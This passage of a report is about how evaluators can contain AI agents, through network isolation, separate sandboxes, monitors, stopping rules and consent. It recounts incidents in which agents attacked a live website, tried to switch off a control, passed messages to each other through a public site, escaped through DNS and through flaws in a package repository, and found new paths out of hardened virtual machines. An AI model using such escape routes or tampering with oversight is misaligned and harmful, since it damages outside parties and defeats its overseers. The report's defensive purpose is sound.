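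| A fast way to stop all runs | At least three more hours of activity after Epoch AI noticed the agents | The decision to carry on after the agents returned to the live site |
| Prior consent | Epoch AI having to deal with an attack from unknown agents | The two returns, which happened despite an agreement |

### Closing the network first

Trajectory Labs started with the internet open and then closed off what the agents had used. With a closed default, the sandbox starts with no route out, and the tester adds only the access the task turns out to need. A mistake then usually means that an agent can't get a file it needs, so the run fails and the tester has to fix the setup, but it doesn't affect anyone outside.

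For the October task, the tester would put the local copy of Epoch AI's website inside the sandbox for the agents to search. An agent that recognised the copy and worked out the real site's address could not reach the site, because it would have no internet connection.

The tester also has to cut off outside DNS lookups, because a lookup can carry information out of the sandbox. This risk is easy to overlook because lookups seem only to turn names into addresses. The cryptographer Matthew Green reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that OpenAI paused some training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot.

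Some tasks can't run offline, perhaps because they depend on live data, and for these the tester needs an allowlist. But an allowlist only controls which sites agents can reach, not what they do there. If Trajectory Labs had allowed access to Epoch AI's live site so that agents could read its public pages, the agents could still have attacked it as they did.

Each permitted connection also gives the agents something to attack. OpenAI's agents had only one permitted connection, through the package repository, and they reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the repository. According to Green, OpenAI then rebuilt the machine without fixing a separate operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Where possible, a tester should give agents a saved copy of what they need, and keep the software behind any live connection up to date.

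### Separating agents and protecting the controls

Each agent needs its own sandbox, its own packages and its own copy of the website. Agents can safely share a store of packages only if the tester fills it beforehand and no agent can change it. A cache that fetches new packages on request is unsafe, because one agent's request changes what the next agent finds. A shared copy of the website is also unsafe if it has a comment form or a search history where agents can leave text.

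This separation works only if the network is closed too. In AISI's July test, one agent left messages for the others on a public website, and no arrangement of the sandboxes could have stopped them from communicating there.

The network controls should run on a separate machine for which the agents have no password or key, so that an agent that gains full control of its own machine still can't change them. AISI wrote after its own incident that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The tester can still leave a simulated control inside the sandbox, as Trajectory Labs did, to see whether the agents will tamper with it.

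### Monitoring, stopping and asking first

A live monitor checks agents' actions as they take them, and ideally holds back any that fall outside the test. Monitoring a mathematics task should be much easier than monitoring a hacking exercise like Irregular's. Nothing in the October task called for a database attack, so a single alert would have been a good reason to investigate. In a sealed sandbox, any attempt to connect to the outside is also a useful warning sign.

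Somebody must then be able to stop every agent at once. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the quickest way is to cut off its replies, since the agent's loop can't continue without them. The tester also has to shut down the sandboxes, because programs the agents have already started will keep running.

A stopping rule set in advance would have helped more than a faster off switch, since Trajectory Labs chose to carry on after its agents returned to the live site. People in the middle of an interesting experiment are badly placed to decide whether to stop it. The tester could, for example, commit to ending all runs at the first unauthorised contact with a real system and restarting only after a review.

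Before the first run, the tester should also list the organisations whose systems the agents might touch, get their agreement, and exchange details for contacts who will answer at night. This list can't be complete if the agents have unrestricted internet access. Trajectory Labs could easily have asked Epoch AI, but nobody planning the test would have thought to ask the operator of the web reader. Consent works best for the few systems on an allowlist and is a poor substitute for isolation.

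### What OpenAI and AISI do now

OpenAI has gone furthest towards full isolation, though it took several attempts. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI was reviewing jobs individually before letting them resume. It removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it doesn't need them. It also began separating its networks so that a break-in at one service would not expose the rest. The escape through DNS happened the following month.

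On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons as the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers that keep programs separate from the real machine. They also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI resumed training with stronger defences.

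In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three groups, covering research, use by its own staff and release to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

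At the October agents' rate of about 3.4 requests a second, 35 seconds is enough for roughly 120 requests, but someone first has to notice a problem and give the order. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports a second rule, under which OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so the process stops even if they are only unsure. The same agents could make about 6,000 requests in that time, far fewer than the 36,411 they made in three hours.

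OpenAI designed these measures for models in development, which may not have finished safety training, and it notes that customers use its released models in different settings. Trajectory Labs' advice also covers released models. Argon's agents attacked a website even though the model had been through safety training and was covered by Google's API safeguards, so testers have little reason to treat a released model as safe enough for an open network.

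AISI still allows internet access in its evaluations, but only where staff can justify it, which is reasonable for an institute that has to measure what an attacker with an internet connection could do. After the July incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made the changes it had announced to internet access, monitoring and evaluation design. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that this first phase of work allowed it to resume most of its evaluations.

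AISI also admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Other testers could easily make the same mistake.

One of OpenAI's proposals might help with this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this will eventually amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. A small tester could manage a one-page version. To fill it in honestly, Trajectory Labs would have had to write that only Google's safeguards protected Epoch AI's website from its agents.

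### Does isolation spoil the test?

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, as saying that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". This is a good argument for some hacking tests, but it does little to justify the October setup, because the agents needed a website to search and a copy of one would have been enough.

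One drawback of a copy is that agents may recognise it, as some did in October. An agent that knows it is in a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may treat the test as a game and behave worse, so results from an isolated test need some caution. The October agents' behaviour in isolation was still informative, since they tried to switch off a control during the offline round.

Testers can also compromise, for example by intercepting only the agents' outgoing messages, as Vals AI did in its refund test. In October this would have stopped messages sent under false identities from reaching Epoch AI's staff, but the agents could still have probed Epoch AI's servers, because an agent that can request a page can also send a malicious request.

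### The burden on small testers

A small company can't assign whole teams to containment, as OpenAI can, and doesn't have a national security agency to help it, as AISI did. It may also have very little time. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. eWeek describes the new controls as a substantial overhead even for OpenAI.

Small testers don't have to build everything themselves, though. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* followed in August 2025, with tools for running an agent's actions inside an isolated environment. AISI has since published an engineering playbook of its methods, and its Transect tool helps a reviewer follow what an agent did. Full isolation is also simpler in one respect than what Trajectory Labs attempted, because the tester doesn't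 have to guess which routes the agents will find.

Testers who use free tools still have to make the important decisions themselves. AISI had published its sandboxing toolkit almost a year before its own incident, and in July no agent broke out of the sandbox. The incident happened through the internet connection that AISI had chosen to leave open.

Developers could do more by setting conditions for the companies that test their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions practices the company has developed for third-party evaluators. But conditions in a testing contract don't bind a tester who buys access to a publicly available model. To cover those testers, a developer would have to put the conditions in its ordinary terms of use or rely on a common standard.

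### Flaws in isolated systems

A test environment that is meant to be isolated can also turn out to have internet access, as OpenAI says happened in Irregular's tests. Testers can check for this by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before every run. The check takes a few seconds and would probably have exposed the mistake in May.

Flaws in the sandbox software are harder to find. In March 2026 AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers, a common and fairly lightweight kind of sandbox. A tester could use its results to choose a stronger sandbox for a stronger model. But a benchmark can only cover weaknesses its designers know about, and OpenAI's models found new ones in systems that the company's engineers had hardened.

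The usual safeguard is several layers of containment. An agent that escapes its virtual machine then reaches a network with no route out, and its arrival sets off an alarm. This helps as long as the layers don't share a weakness, such as one administrator password that opens all of them. A flawed sandbox is still much better than an open connection, because an agent has to find the flaw before it can reach anyone.

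### Whether security is enough

In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face, calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle". A tester can strengthen the sandbox, she says, but "your agents are going to be much more capable in six months". If they still have the same motivations, they will look for whatever holes remain.

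She is probably right about the long run, but the October agents didn't need to be especially capable. They used a second address, a public web reader and a shared cache, and ordinary precautions would have closed all three routes. Irregular took a similar view of its own case, saying that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though this may stop being true as models improve.

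Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents with its models to a failure of operational security and to two problems in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. A sealed sandbox doesn't fix either problem in the models, but it protects people outside the test while researchers work on those problems. To do that work, researchers need to provoke the behaviour repeatedly, in tests much like the October one.

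Cotra also wants minimum standards for everyone. She told Axios that the problem could not be solved without agreed "rules of the road", enforced equally. Competition makes these standards more urgent, because a company that builds a careful copy of a website and waits for consent will deliver results later than one that puts its agents online right away. A client in a hurry may not ask how the faster company ran its tests.
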